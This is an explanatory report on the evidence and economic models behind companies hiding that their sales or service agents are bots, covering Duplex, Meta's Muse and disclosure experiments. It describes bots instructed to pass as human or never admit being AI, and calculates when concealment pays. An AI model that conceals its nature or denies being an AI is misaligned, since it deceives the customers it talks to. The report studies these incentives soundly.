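# Commercial incentives against disclosing AI agents, and the evidence for them

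## What it means to disclose an AI agent, and how the effect is measured

Companies use software agents, or bots, to phone customers, answer their questions, recommend products and handle complaints. Some bots follow a script and others run on a language model, and many now sound or write enough like a person that customers may not realize they are dealing with a machine. Disclosing an AI agent usually means telling the customer that it is a machine. Researchers in marketing and information systems have tested how this affects sales and trust. Some studies found heavy losses, which would give companies a commercial reason not to disclose, while others found no loss.

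The issue drew wide public attention in May 2018, when Google presented Duplex, a system that phones businesses to book tables and appointments for users. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, wrote that the people who answered apparently had no idea they were talking to a robot. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, the company's technical announcement, explained that the system inserts "hmm"s and "uh"s, and sometimes pauses before replying to a complicated sentence, to make conversations feel more natural. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying". Within two days Google promised a product with "disclosure built-in".

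By late June, Google's Duplex bot had a disclosure. Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, recorded two of the new opening lines, "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call" and "Hi I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client." The bot still used filler words. In a test call with an Associated Press reporter, it announced itself and immediately said "Um, can I book a table". A company can therefore decide whether to disclose an AI agent separately from whether to give it human-like cues, such as a name, a natural voice or an "um".

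Google's later calling products also disclose that they are automated. The assistant that collects quotes from local tradespeople opens by saying it is an automated system calling on a customer's behalf, according to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026). By November 2026, Google had built the Duplex technology into its Gemini assistant, which identifies itself as an AI when it phones a business, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). Duplex and Gemini phone businesses on behalf of consumers, whereas most of the research concerns bots that companies use to talk to their own customers. In both cases, whoever runs the bot has to decide whether to disclose it.

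### What a company can tell the customer

A company can announce the bot at the start, as Google has done since the summer of 2018, or have the bot admit to being a machine only when asked. It can also say nothing, or have the bot claim to be human. If the company does not tell customers that a bot is a machine, this report calls it a "hidden bot", whether or not the bot also claims to be human.

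These options can overlap. A bot that truthfully says it is an AI when asked remains undisclosed to customers who never ask. Staying silent can also imply that the bot is human. Tufekci complained about Duplex that an undisclosed AI caller that says "ummm" is already pretending to be human, even if it never tells an outright lie.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Disclosure by Design* that AI models should say that they are AI whenever a user asks directly. A chat label or recorded preamble belongs to the interface, they reason, so a firm that builds a service on another company's model can leave it out. Disclosure trained into the model would carry over to the service, and would not interrupt people who have chosen to role-play with a chatbot. The researchers tested how reliably current models disclose when asked, using 7,000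 text cases and 42,000 voice cases. Models often disclosed under plain instructions. They disclosed much less often when given a persona ("You are a female called Jane"), and an instruction never to admit to being an AI could suppress disclosure almost entirely. For now, whether a bot discloses when asked depends heavily on the company that writes its instructions, much as the opening announcement does.

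All of this concerns identity disclosure, which means telling people that the agent is a machine. Intent disclosure means telling them what the agent has been instructed to achieve. The Duplex line about "calling to make a reservation for a client" does both, since it identifies the caller as automated and gives the purpose of the call. A company can easily make one disclosure without the other. In the original announcement, Leviathan and Matias promised to be clear about "the intent of the call" but made no such promise about the nature of the caller. Conversely, a shop's bot might introduce itself as an AI assistant without mentioning that the shop has told it to push a sponsored brand. That instruction may well matter more than the bot's identity to a customer deciding whether to follow its recommendation.

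Labelling AI-generated content is different from disclosing an AI agent. A note under a product photograph or a watermark in an audio file can show that AI generated the material, but it doesn't tell customers whether they are talking to a bot. Evidence about how people react to labelled pictures or headlines therefore may not apply to bots.

### The comparison that matters

The disclosure penalty is the fall in sales, responses, trust or satisfaction caused by telling people they are dealing with a bot, compared with using *the same bot* without telling them. It is easy to confuse with the gap between a bot and a human employee, as a recent episode at Meta shows.

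In September 2026 Meta was testing phone calls by its AI assistant, Muse. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, found that the company was handing some calls to people in call centres. One employee complained that a tester learned only afterwards that a human had made the call. According to 凤凰网's *Meta测试真人代Muse拨打电话，引发内部隐私争议* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, a Meta vice-president told staff that human callers raised the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests, and that calls by the AI alone did less well. TechSpot said Meta was running the experiment because businesses had begun hanging up when they realised they were talking to an AI.

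The gap in success rates may be partly due to listeners recognising that the caller is a machine. But a human caller may also cope better with a bad line or an unexpected question, and the same vice-president said that Meta was still working to improve the AI's calling ability. Her figures combine the effects of skill, voice and the listener's knowledge that the caller is an AI. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, Meta would have to let Muse make every call and decide at random which calls open with an announcement.

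Google's own evidence from 2018 has a similar flaw. Scott Huffman, then the vice-president of engineering for the Google Assistant, told reporters that people hung up on an early, awkward prototype and that the success rate rose with every step towards a more natural voice. That is evidence about voice quality, not about how the finished, natural-sounding Duplex fared with and without its opening line. Even a test of that line would need care, because it disclosed both that the caller was a machine and that it was recording the call. The AP reporter's objection in the test call was to the recording.

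The two comparisons are also useful for different business decisions. A company deciding whether to replace its sales staff should compare the bot with the staff. Only the comparison between the disclosed bot and the hidden one measures the incentive to hide, and a company that has already automated should use it when deciding whether to disclose.

### What researchers count

Studies of disclosure measure different outcomes, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their findings. Some record whether people answer or stay on the line. Some measure conversion, the share of contacted customers who buy, book or sign up. Others ask people how much they trusted the bot or how satisfied they were, and a few track whether customers come back.

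These measures can move in opposite directions. Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2022) contrast two earlier findings in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*. A field experiment with a Chinese lender found that disclosure cut loan renewals by 79.7%, while their own laboratory study of a text chatbot in retail found that disclosure made the bot more likeable. The two findings are compatible, because a person can appreciate a company's candour and still not want to discuss a loan with software. However, the studies differ in country, product and channel, so the contrast proves little by itself.

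The safest denominator for measuring the effect of disclosure is everyone a company contacts, because disclosure can change who stays on the line. Suppose a company phones 100 customers with a hidden bot, and 90 stay on the line and 18 buy. It phones another 100 with the same bot disclosed, and 50 stay and 15 buy. Conversion has fallen from 18% to 15%. Among those who stayed, however, the share who bought has risen from 20% to 30%, because the announcement drove off mainly people who were not going to buy anyway. A satisfaction survey at the end of the call would reach only the people who stayed, so it might well show an improvement.

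The measured effect also depends on how long the experiment runs. Customers can hang up in a second or buy in minutes, but repeat business takes months to observe. An experiment that ends with the sale will miss any later loss of business from customers who discover that the company misled them, and any loyalty the company earns by being honest.

### Kinds of study

A field experiment randomly assigns real customers to different treatments in the course of ordinary business. In the lender's field experiment, a voice bot phoned existing customers about renewing a loan, and chance determined whether and when it disclosed that it was a bot. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in renewals can be attributed to the disclosure. The customers are also spending their own money, and most do not know that anyone is studying them. But a field experiment usually records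 what customers did, not what they believed. It also covers one company and one product at one moment, so a result from a Chinese lender may be a poor guide to an American airline's complaints line.

Laboratory games are less realistic but give researchers more control. Schanke and colleagues recruited 1,118 people in the United States and Canada through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, to play a short trust game. Each player chose "in" or "out". Going in meant relying on a partner who could either take the money and leave the player with nothing, or roll a die that gave both sides a five-in-six chance of a payoff. The partner was always a bot programmed to roll every time, but only some players learned beforehand that it was a machine. Some also received a message first, as text, in a standard computer voice, or in a synthetic clone of the player's own voice.

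About 75% of players chose "in" whether or not they knew their partner was a machine. The highest rate, 89.5%, was among players who heard their own cloned voice and knew it was a machine, but it was not significantly different from the rate among those who heard the clone without knowing. With 458 players in the disclosed groups and 660 in the others, the overall result is still compatible with a gap of roughly five percentage points in either direction, but not with a drop anywhere near as large as the lender's drop in renewals.

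Schanke and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because their voices, built from rough telephone recordings, revealed that the speaker was a machine. If so, the announcement told many players what they had already guessed. This problem affects every study of disclosure. If half of the people facing a "hidden" bot have seen through it, disclosure changes only the other half's beliefs, and the measured effect will be roughly half of what it would be for a bot that nobody suspected. Schanke and colleagues also concede that it is unclear how relevant trust in their game is to sales. Their conclusion that people showed no bias towards humans over AI agents is less well supported, because no player faced a human partner and the experiment compared only a disclosed bot with an undisclosed one.

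The cheapest method is the imagined-scenario survey, in which participants read a description ("you contact your bank, and an AI assistant replies") and rate how much they would trust the bot or how likely they would be to buy. Researchers can test dozens of wordings and ask people for their reasons, which helps them work out why disclosure has an effect. But participants don't buy anything or sit through a call, and they read the disclosure more attentively than a distracted customer would. Schanke and colleagues chose a game with a real decision partly because they expected it to reflect behaviour better than imagined scenarios.

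### Percentages and percentage points

The 79.7% figure is a relative fall, so you can't tell from it alone how many customers the lender lost. If *h* is the conversion rate with the hidden bot and *d* the rate with the disclosed one, the fall in percentage points is *h* − *d*, and the relative fall is (*h* − *d*) / *h*. The starting rates below are invented to show how much the two measures can differ.

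| Hidden bot | Disclosed bot | Fall in points | Relative fall | Sales lost per 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 15.9 | 79.7% | 1,594 |
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.6 | 79.7% | 159 |
| 80% | 64.1% | 15.9 | 19.9% | 1,594 |

If each sale earns $50 in profit, disclosure would cost the company in the top row about $80,000 per 10,000 calls and the company in the middle row about $8,000, although a headline would report the same percentage drop in sales for both. The company in the bottom row would lose as much as the one in the top row, despite a much smaller percentage drop.

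Relative figures are useful for comparing products that sell at very different rates, but they are unreliable when few people buy. If each group receives 500 calls, a drop from ten buyers to two is an 80% fall based on a difference of eight people.

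## The argument that competition rewards hiding the bot

If customers buy less from a bot once they know it is one, a company that hides its bot will outsell one that discloses it, at least until someone finds out. Suppose also that customers often can't tell a good bot from a person, that they seldom learn the truth or do little about it when they do, and that a rival willing to hide its bot can take business from a company that discloses. Companies left to themselves would then disclose too little, even if their managers would prefer to be honest.

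Each of these premises could turn out to be false, and the argument needs all of them.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| Disclosure lowers sales | How far sales and responses fall in field experiments; What disclosure does to trust, satisfaction and cooperation, and why; When the penalty shrinks or reverses, and whether it is fading; Design choices that lower the cost of disclosure |
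| Customers often cannot tell, and discovery is rare or cheap | Whether hidden bots are found out, and what discovery costs |
| Rivals who hide take business from those who tell | Three other views: honesty pays, mandates do harm, customers have a right to know |
| An unregulated market therefore discloses too little | Whether telling customers protects them; What the law requires, and whether it changes the incentive |

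### Where the premises come from

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the lender's field experiment, the best-known evidence that disclosure reduces sales. Besides the 79.7% fall, it reports that the hidden bot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, said in a press release (*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times Compared to Some Human Employees*, 2019) that chatbots have "almost zero marginal costs" and that customer pushback is the main reason companies don't use them more. On this evidence, a company that hides its bot can match a proficient worker's sales at almost no marginal cost.

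Even a smaller loss may tempt a company to hide its bot. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers, Yuqian Xu and her co-authors found that announcing the bot cut the chance of a response by about 11%. According to *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, managers might conclude that transparency costs too much because small losses add up across an industry as large as freight dispatching. Xu, however, recommends keeping the disclosure and making the bot sound more human.

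Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, marketing researchers at the University of Göttingen, named the conflict the "chatbot disclosure dilemma". In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, they write that their results imply that companies wanting to keep customers should avoid disclosing a bot in online chats, except where it fails to solve the customer's problem. That advice goes further than their data, in which disclosure reduced trust for critical requests but not for routine ones. They also doubt that companies can keep hiding a bot's identity, ethically or legally, so they supply a premise of the argument without recommending concealment.

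The Göttingen group illustrated the dilemma with two large companies. The energy utility E.ON had a bot that introduced itself as a bot, while the telecoms company Vodafone had one that did not. Companies with similar customer-service needs can therefore choose differently, but the example doesn't show which choice earned more. It is also weak evidence about competition, because a customer who dislikes E.ON's bot can't switch to Vodafone for electricity.

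### When hiding pays

Suppose a company sells by phone. As before, *h* is the conversion rate with the hidden bot and *d* the rate with the disclosed one. Let *m* be the profit on each sale before the cost of the call, *q* the chance that a hidden call leads to discovery, and *L* the company's loss when it does. Hiding pays if

(*h* − *d*) × *m* > *q* × *L*

The left side is the extra profit per call from hiding, and the right side is the expected cost of discovery.

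Suppose, using invented figures, that a hidden bot converts 20% of calls, each sale earns $50, and each discovery costs the company $2,500. If disclosure cuts conversion by 79.7%, to 4.06%, hiding the bot earns an extra $7.97 per call. Dividing that by $2,500 gives a threshold of about 0.32%, so the company gains by hiding the bot unless customers find out on more than about one call in 314.

If conversion falls by 13%, which is closer to the drop in responses among the truck drivers, it ends up at 17.4% and hiding the bot is worth $1.30 a call. The threshold is then about 0.05%, or one call in 1,923. For hiding to make sense, a company facing this smaller fall would need to be about six times as good at avoiding discovery as one facing the larger fall.

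The $2,500 is lost each time a customer discovers the bot, for example through a refund and the loss of that customer's future business. Public exposure is more like a single event that damages the whole company. Over 10,000 calls, hiding the bot earns an extra $79,700 if the fall is large and $13,000 if it is small, and the company should compare those sums with the chance of a scandal multiplied by its cost. That chance and cost probably grow as a company makes more calls, since more people could notice the bot and reporters take more interest in a well-known company. If they stayed fixed, the companies that call the most people would have the most reason to hide it.

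### Human, disclosed bot or hidden bot

A company can also have a person make the call. Suppose a human call costs $3, a bot call costs $0.10, and the person sells as well as the hidden bot, as the lender's proficient workers did.

| Who calls | Conversion | Profit on sales, per call | Cost of call | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20% | $10.00 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| Hidden bot, before any cost of discovery | 20% | $10.00 | $0.10 | $9.90 |
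| Disclosed bot, 13% fall | 17.4% | $8.70 | $0.10 | $8.60 |
| Disclosed bot, 79.7% fall | 4.06% | $2.03 | $0.10 | $1.93 |

A duty to disclose rules out the hidden bot, so the company has to choose between the human and the disclosed bot. After the small fall in sales it keeps the bot and loses $1.30 a call, while after the large fall it goes back to people and loses $2.90. It switches when the fall reaches 29%, because the sales lost to disclosure then cancel out the $2.90 saved on labour. A disclosure law therefore sends work back to people only if disclosure reduces sales by a large amount. Mozafari and colleagues similarly write that if disclosure became legally inevitable, companies would have to ask whether to use chatbots at all.

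The hiding condition also changes if the company can use human staff. After the large fall, its best honest choice is human staff, who earn it $7.00 a call, rather than a disclosed bot, which earns $1.93. Hiding the bot therefore gains it only $2.90 a call, and the discovery rate below which hiding pays drops from 0.32% to about 0.12%. If customers find out on 0.2% of calls, a hidden bot still earns more than a disclosed one, but human staff earn more than either. Once the fall passes 29%, a larger fall doesn't increase the incentive to hide, unless the company has already let its staff go or can't hire enough of them.

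The comparison depends heavily on which workers the bot replaces. If inexperienced staff sell a quarter as much as the hidden bot, as they did at the lender, they convert 5% of calls and lose the company $0.50 per call. The disclosed bot would do better than that, even with the heavy penalty for disclosure.

The hidden bot may also sell less well than a skilled person. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones at getting borrowers to make overdue repayments. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. In the example, the hidden bot falls behind the human once its conversion rate drops below 14.2%, even if nobody discovers it.

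In 2020, Luo's employer quoted him as saying that disclosed chatbots "are not going anywhere currently" (Fox School of Business, 2020). His remark fits the bottom row of the table, but recent evidence is closer to the row above it. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a disclosed sales bot on shopping, travel and service websites. On 20 sites that already had staffed live chat, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the bot bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with the sites' employees. The bot cost $0.06 per conversation and the employees cost $3.40, which is close to the invented costs above.

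Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the bot. The percentages also leave out anyone who saw the words "I'm an AI shopping assistant" and never typed a message. Still, the bot cost so much less than the staff that it could have sold noticeably less and still cost less per sale. This counts against the idea that disclosure generally drives companies back to human staff. The trial didn't include a hidden bot, so it doesn't show whether companies gain by hiding one.

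The bot's cost advantage may not last. Gartner (2026), a business research company, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. If the bot in the example cost $3 a call, the hidden bot and the human would earn the same $7.00. A company with good staff would have no reason to risk hiding a bot, and if disclosure were required, even a 13% fall would be enough to make companies move work back to people.

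Economists have modelled the same three-way choice in a neighbouring setting. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, consider people who post on platforms such as YouTube and can make their own material, use AI and label it, or use AI and hide it. This concerns content labels, not bots, but the logic of concealment carries over. Let *f* be the share of its value that AI material keeps once viewers see a label, β the chance that the platform detects hidden AI, and *k* the share of the labelled value that survives when viewers learn that the creator concealed it. If there is no fine, a creator who uses AI does better to hide it when

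(1 − β) + β*fk* > *f*

Wu and colleagues illustrate their results with β = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8. At those values the platform detects 60% of hidden AI, but a creator still gains by hiding whenever *f* is below about 0.77, that is, whenever a label would reduce the material's value by more than 23%. In the phone example, a detection rate well under 1% is enough to make hiding unprofitable, because the company loses $2,500 over a call that earns about $10, while a creator loses only part of the revenue from one video. Evidence that people often spot hidden bots therefore can't show that hiding is unprofitable without evidence of what those people do next.

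The model also predicts that when all three choices coexist, creators whose viewers most dislike AI will make their own material, those in the middle will use AI and hide it, and those with the most receptive viewers will use it openly. If companies behave the same way, they will keep human staff where customers hate bots, and hidden bots will be most common where customers mildly dislike them.

### When rivals hide

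So far the company has been choosing alone. Now suppose two lenders have equally good bots and each must decide whether to disclose. The invented figures below are profits per call, with lender A's first.

| | B discloses | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | $9, $9 | $6, $11 |
| **A hides** | $11, $6 | $8, $8 |

If B discloses, A earns $11 by hiding and $9 by disclosing. If B hides, A earns $8 by hiding and $6 by disclosing. A earns more by hiding either way, and so does B. Both therefore hide and earn $8 each, although they would have earned $9 each if both had disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

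Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that customers put off by A's announcement go to B, which seems to offer a human. When both lenders disclose, these customers have no better alternative, and most of them stay. The second is that hiding a bot hurts both lenders, because customers who hear about hidden bots become wary of every caller.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes a similar shared cost for AI products of uncertain quality. A buyer who can't tell good products from bad judges each one by the average, and buys only if

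(1 − λ)*u*<sub>H</sub> + λ*u*<sub>L</sub> ≥ *p*

where λ is the share of bad products, *u*<sub>H</sub> and *u*<sub>L</sub> are the values of a good and a bad one, and *p* is the price. As λ rises, buyers walk away from the good products as well. If customers regard a bot as the worse product, every company that hides one raises λ for its competitors, including those that employ people.

Without these assumptions there may be no dilemma. Suppose that customers who refuse a disclosed bot's loan offer don't borrow from anyone, and that nobody becomes wary. Then, using the earlier figures for the small fall, each lender earns $9.90 if both hide and $8.60 if both disclose. Hiding is still each lender's best choice, but it is now also best for the two lenders together. Whether the market discloses too little then depends entirely on how much hiding harms customers.

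Companies would also view a disclosure law differently in the two cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule that bound both lenders would raise each one's profit from $8 to $9, so both should welcome it. They might adopt a code of conduct themselves, though each would be tempted to cheat. In the other case, the same rule would cost each lender $1.30 a call, so both should oppose it.

A field experiment at one company can't show which case applies, because it measures only what happens when that company discloses and its rivals carry on as before. If the rivals are hiding their bots, the experiment compares the $8 that A earns when both hide with the $6 it earns when only A discloses. It doesn't measure what happens when everyone discloses. The lender's 79.7% fall may therefore exaggerate the effect of a general duty to disclose if many of the lost customers went to a competitor, but it may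 not if they decided against a loan.

Hiding a bot also works only if some customers don't draw conclusions from a company's silence. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* examines hidden add-on prices, such as the cost of printer ink. Companies would gain nothing by hiding a price if all customers reasoned that it was probably high, but hiding can survive when some customers don't think about the add-on at all. Similarly, a company gains from an undisclosed bot only when people assume that an unannounced caller is human, and fewer people may assume this as bots become common. Suspicion won't necessarily make companies disclose, because a bot can also claim to be a person, so a company with human staff needs a credible way to prove that its callers are human.

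An honest company that warns customers about a competitor's hidden bots may not win them over, for a reason Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing". A customer who learns that a cheap printer uses expensive ink can still buy the printer and get ink elsewhere, so the company that warned them gains no sale. A customer who learns that a lender uses hidden bots might likewise keep its cheaper loan and ask for a human when something goes wrong. The parallel is loose, because some people who dislike bots would surely leave once warned, but the honest company profits from its warning only if enough of them do.

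A platform that sets the rules for the companies or creators on it may not solve the problem either. In Wu and colleagues' model, the platform takes a share of the revenue and sets the fine for hiding AI. Once AI material is good enough, the platform makes the most money by setting the fine at zero.

That leaves managers who would disclose on principle, even at some cost. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that when unethical conduct cuts costs, competition lowers prices and business owners' incomes, which makes owners less willing to pay for ethical conduct. He adds that competition may encourage ethical conduct in the long run by making people richer. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim. In their model, intense competition does not make suppliers less ethical if they care about the consequences of their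 actions. The exceptions are highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, whose standards competition may lower. If they are right, competition puts the most pressure on the organisations that would otherwise disclose whatever the cost.

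## Three other views: honesty pays, mandates do harm, customers have a right to know

A company gains from hiding its bot only if customers infer nothing from its silence. Economists have argued since the early 1980s that customers should infer something from it. If customers prefer people, companies with human staff will say so, customers will assume that the silent companies use bots, and hiding a bot will gain nothing. On this view, honesty pays and no disclosure law is needed. Some critics oppose such laws for a different reason. They fear that disclosure will scare customers away from a bot that would have served them well. Other people hold that a company owes its customers the truth, whatever the effect on sales.

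### How silence can give a bot away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can withhold information, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer will assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". If he says there are at least six, the buyer will assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller can't do better than state the true number.

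Economists call this "unraveling". *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes how the best company discloses first to set itself apart. The second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stays silent.

Suppose that a third of lenders use human staff, a third use a bot that passes the call to a person on request, and a third use a bot alone. Customers who know which they are dealing with buy on 20% of calls with human staff, 12% with the bot that can pass them to a person, and 4% with the bot alone. Customers who don't know buy at the average rate for all the lenders that say nothing. With these invented figures, the process runs as follows.

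| Lenders that say nothing | Conversion if silent | Who gains by speaking up |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 12% | Lenders with human staff, who rise to 20% |
| All those with bots | 8% | Lenders whose bot hands over to a person, who rise to 12% |
| Those with a bot alone | 4% | Nobody |

The lenders that use only a bot end up selling on 4% of calls whether or not they disclose it. Grossman showed that the result holds without competition or repeat business. He assumed a single seller whose customers never come back, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading them, and found that it would still disclose. He concluded that governments have no reason to require disclosure if it costs nothing.

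Some companies do advertise their human staff. The phone company T-Mobile ran commercials promising "real help from real people" during American football playoff games (Cantor 2019, *T-Mobile Bashes Bots, Advocates For "Real People" Before NFL Playoffs Audience*). In *We Pledge People, Not Bots*, AnswerConnect promises to always use real people in its customer service. But unraveling also requires customers to become suspicious of companies that make no such promise, and a few advertisements may not have that effect.

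A sales call is also too short for the seller to mention everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they respond with "extreme skepticism" and he discloses everything. In a second version, buyers can take in only a limited number of facts, so he reports the most favourable ones, and buyers conclude only that the rest are no better. The second version seems closer to a two-minute call, in which a lender may prefer to talk about its interest rate even if its callers are human.

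Not everyone prefers a person to a bot. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 50% said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, although 87% called the option of reaching a human essential. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when customers' tastes differ, both good and bad companies may withhold information even if disclosure is free. Dranove and Jin explain that the extra information can make customers more responsive to price, and the companies would rather avoid the resulting price competition.

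### Proving that a caller is human

Grossman's seller can't lie because buyers can check what he says by counting the apples or weighing the diamond. A customer has no similar way to check, after a phone call, whether the caller was human. Grossman remarks in a footnote that when only a few specific facts matter, a buyer would "simply ask" about them, and a customer can ask a caller whether it is human. But Gausen and colleagues' tests showed that a company can instruct its bot not to admit that it is an AI. From January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers who want a person to one within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That helps customers who want to leave a bot, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a person or a bot answered.

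Customers will readily believe a caller that admits to being a machine, so companies with human staff are the ones that must prove their callers are human. How far customers can believe them depends on the penalty for lying, which in turn depends on deception law.

Grossman points out that sellers can offer a warranty on qualities that buyers can't easily check. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if one breaks down. A bank could likewise promise $500 to any customer whom it connects to a bot without saying so. A bank with human staff could afford this promise because it would rarely have to pay, but a bank with hidden bots could not. But while a driver can easily tell that a car has broken down, only the bank's own records show whether a customer spoke to a bot. An outside auditor could inspect them, but Dranove and Jin warn that a certifier who depends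 on fees from the companies it judges has a conflict of interest, as the bond-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

If no company can prove that its staff are human, those with human staff may not survive. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* describes a market where buyers can judge products only by their average quality, and good sellers leave once the price no longer covers their costs. Suppose customers would pay $20 for a service with human staff and $8 for one with bots, and the human service costs $15 to provide. If a quarter of the companies have hidden bots, customers will pay $17. If half do, customers will pay only $14, and the companies with human staff must automate or close. Full disclosure prevents this because customers pay each company for what it offers. Companies that employ people could therefore have more to gain from an enforceable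 disclosure law than honest companies that use bots.

### Whether customers suspect silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a laboratory game. One player chose whether to reveal private information, and a second player acted on what the first did or did not reveal. The first players disclosed favourable information, as the theory predicts, but withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected the second player to be trusting, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many of the second players were not suspicious enough when the first player revealed nothing.

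Jin and colleagues found this when participants did not get repeated feedback, and most customers who deal with a hidden bot don't get it either. A customer who believes she spoke to a person has learned nothing from the call that would make her warier next time. But the company can compare scripts over thousands of calls and learn how trusting its customers are. A VoxEU column on the experiments recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". That could mean telling people that a caller that doesn't say whether it is human may well be a machine.

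The lender's experiment in *Machines vs. Humans* is further evidence against unraveling, at least in that market at that time. If customers had already assumed that a caller who made no announcement was a bot, the announcement would not have cut sales so sharply. Customers may have grown more suspicious since 2019, but partial suspicion reduces the gain from hiding a bot without eliminating it. In the lending example above, suppose half the customers assume that a caller who discloses nothing is human and half assume that it is a bot. A hidden bot then sells on 12% of calls, compared with 20% if every customer assumed it was human and 4% if it disclosed that it was a bot.

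Businesses in other industries have also withheld information from customers. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have usually not published their hygiene reports until regulators forced them to. They also cite cigarette makers, all of whom were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because the information would have discouraged people from smoking any brand. A company that employs people on some lines and bots on others might hesitate to advertise its human staff for the same reason, since doing so would prompt customers to ask about the other lines.

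### Repeat custom

Reputation gives companies a separate reason to be honest, and it doesn't require customers to interpret silence. The classic account is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989) explains that, in their model, sellers maintain high quality to protect future profits, because they expect future prices to exceed marginal cost. A company that hides its bot risks losing those profits if customers find out and leave. For example, if each customer is worth $200 in future profit and hiding the bot earns an extra $1.30 a call, the company loses money by hiding it when more than 0.65% of calls lead a customer to discover the bot and leave.

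This protects a bank's regular customers better than it protects people called once by an unfamiliar company. A company that competes on price until its profits are close to zero also has little future profit to lose. Reputation also depends on customers connecting a bad experience to its cause. Dranove and Jin point out that a driver may not know whether a defect wore out the brakes early. Similarly, a borrower who took an unsuitable loan may never learn that a bot sold it to her, or that a person would have advised her differently.

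### When disclosure prevents good trades

The argument against mandates starts from the same experiment as the argument that companies will hide their bots. According to *Machines vs. Humans*, customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and bought less because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The researchers attribute the fall in sales to "a subjective human perception against machines", despite the bots' "objective competence". If they are right, a law requiring disclosure makes people turn down loans they would have been glad to have.

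The loss could be large. Suppose a hidden bot makes 1,000 calls and sells 200 loans, each worth $100 to the borrower and $50 to the lender after all costs. A 79.7% fall in sales would remove about 159 loans and $23,850 of value, two-thirds of which would have gone to the borrowers. In this case the law would hurt the company less than the customers it was meant to protect.

Wu and colleagues make a similar case with a model of creators who post AI material on platforms. When the AI is good, requiring disclosure lowers the average quality of what viewers see, because labels make people undervalue good material and creators use AI less than they should. When the AI is poor, the requirement mainly discourages its use without improving the material. The model is only a rough guide to sales calls, because viewers can often judge a video for themselves.

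Mandates can also distort what companies do. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that when a law requires companies to disclose one aspect of quality, they may invest in that aspect and neglect others. A lender that must disclose its bots could hire untrained people so that it can advertise a human service. The lender's inexperienced workers sold far less than its undisclosed bot.

Grossman himself objected to broad disclosure laws. He argued that a seller who must disclose every material fact, as American securities law requires of companies that issue new stock, will disclose far too much to avoid lawsuits, and buyers won't be able to pick out what matters. He also urged readers to treat his policy conclusion "with extreme caution" because it may not hold when disclosure is costly. His objection to broad laws has little force against a law that requires only a single sentence at the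 start of a call. It would apply better to a law that made companies list every use of AI in their service, including software that routes calls or takes notes.

The argument from lost trades has a weakness too, because sales figures alone can't show whether the loans helped or harmed borrowers. *Machines vs. Humans* judged the bots competent because they sold as many loans as proficient workers did, which measures persuasion. A bot that talked people into loans they couldn't afford would have scored just as well. If the average lost loan would have left the borrower $100 worse off, the same announcement would have saved borrowers $15,900 per 1,000 calls. The argument therefore needs evidence about what happened to the borrowers afterwards.

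### Prejudice or preference

A customer might hang up on a disclosed bot because she wrongly believes it is incompetent. Or she might know that most bots she has dealt with were poor, and reasonably not want to spend ten minutes finding out whether this one is better. Or she might want to discuss her debts with a person. All three reasons would reduce sales, but only the mistaken belief is clearly a prejudice.

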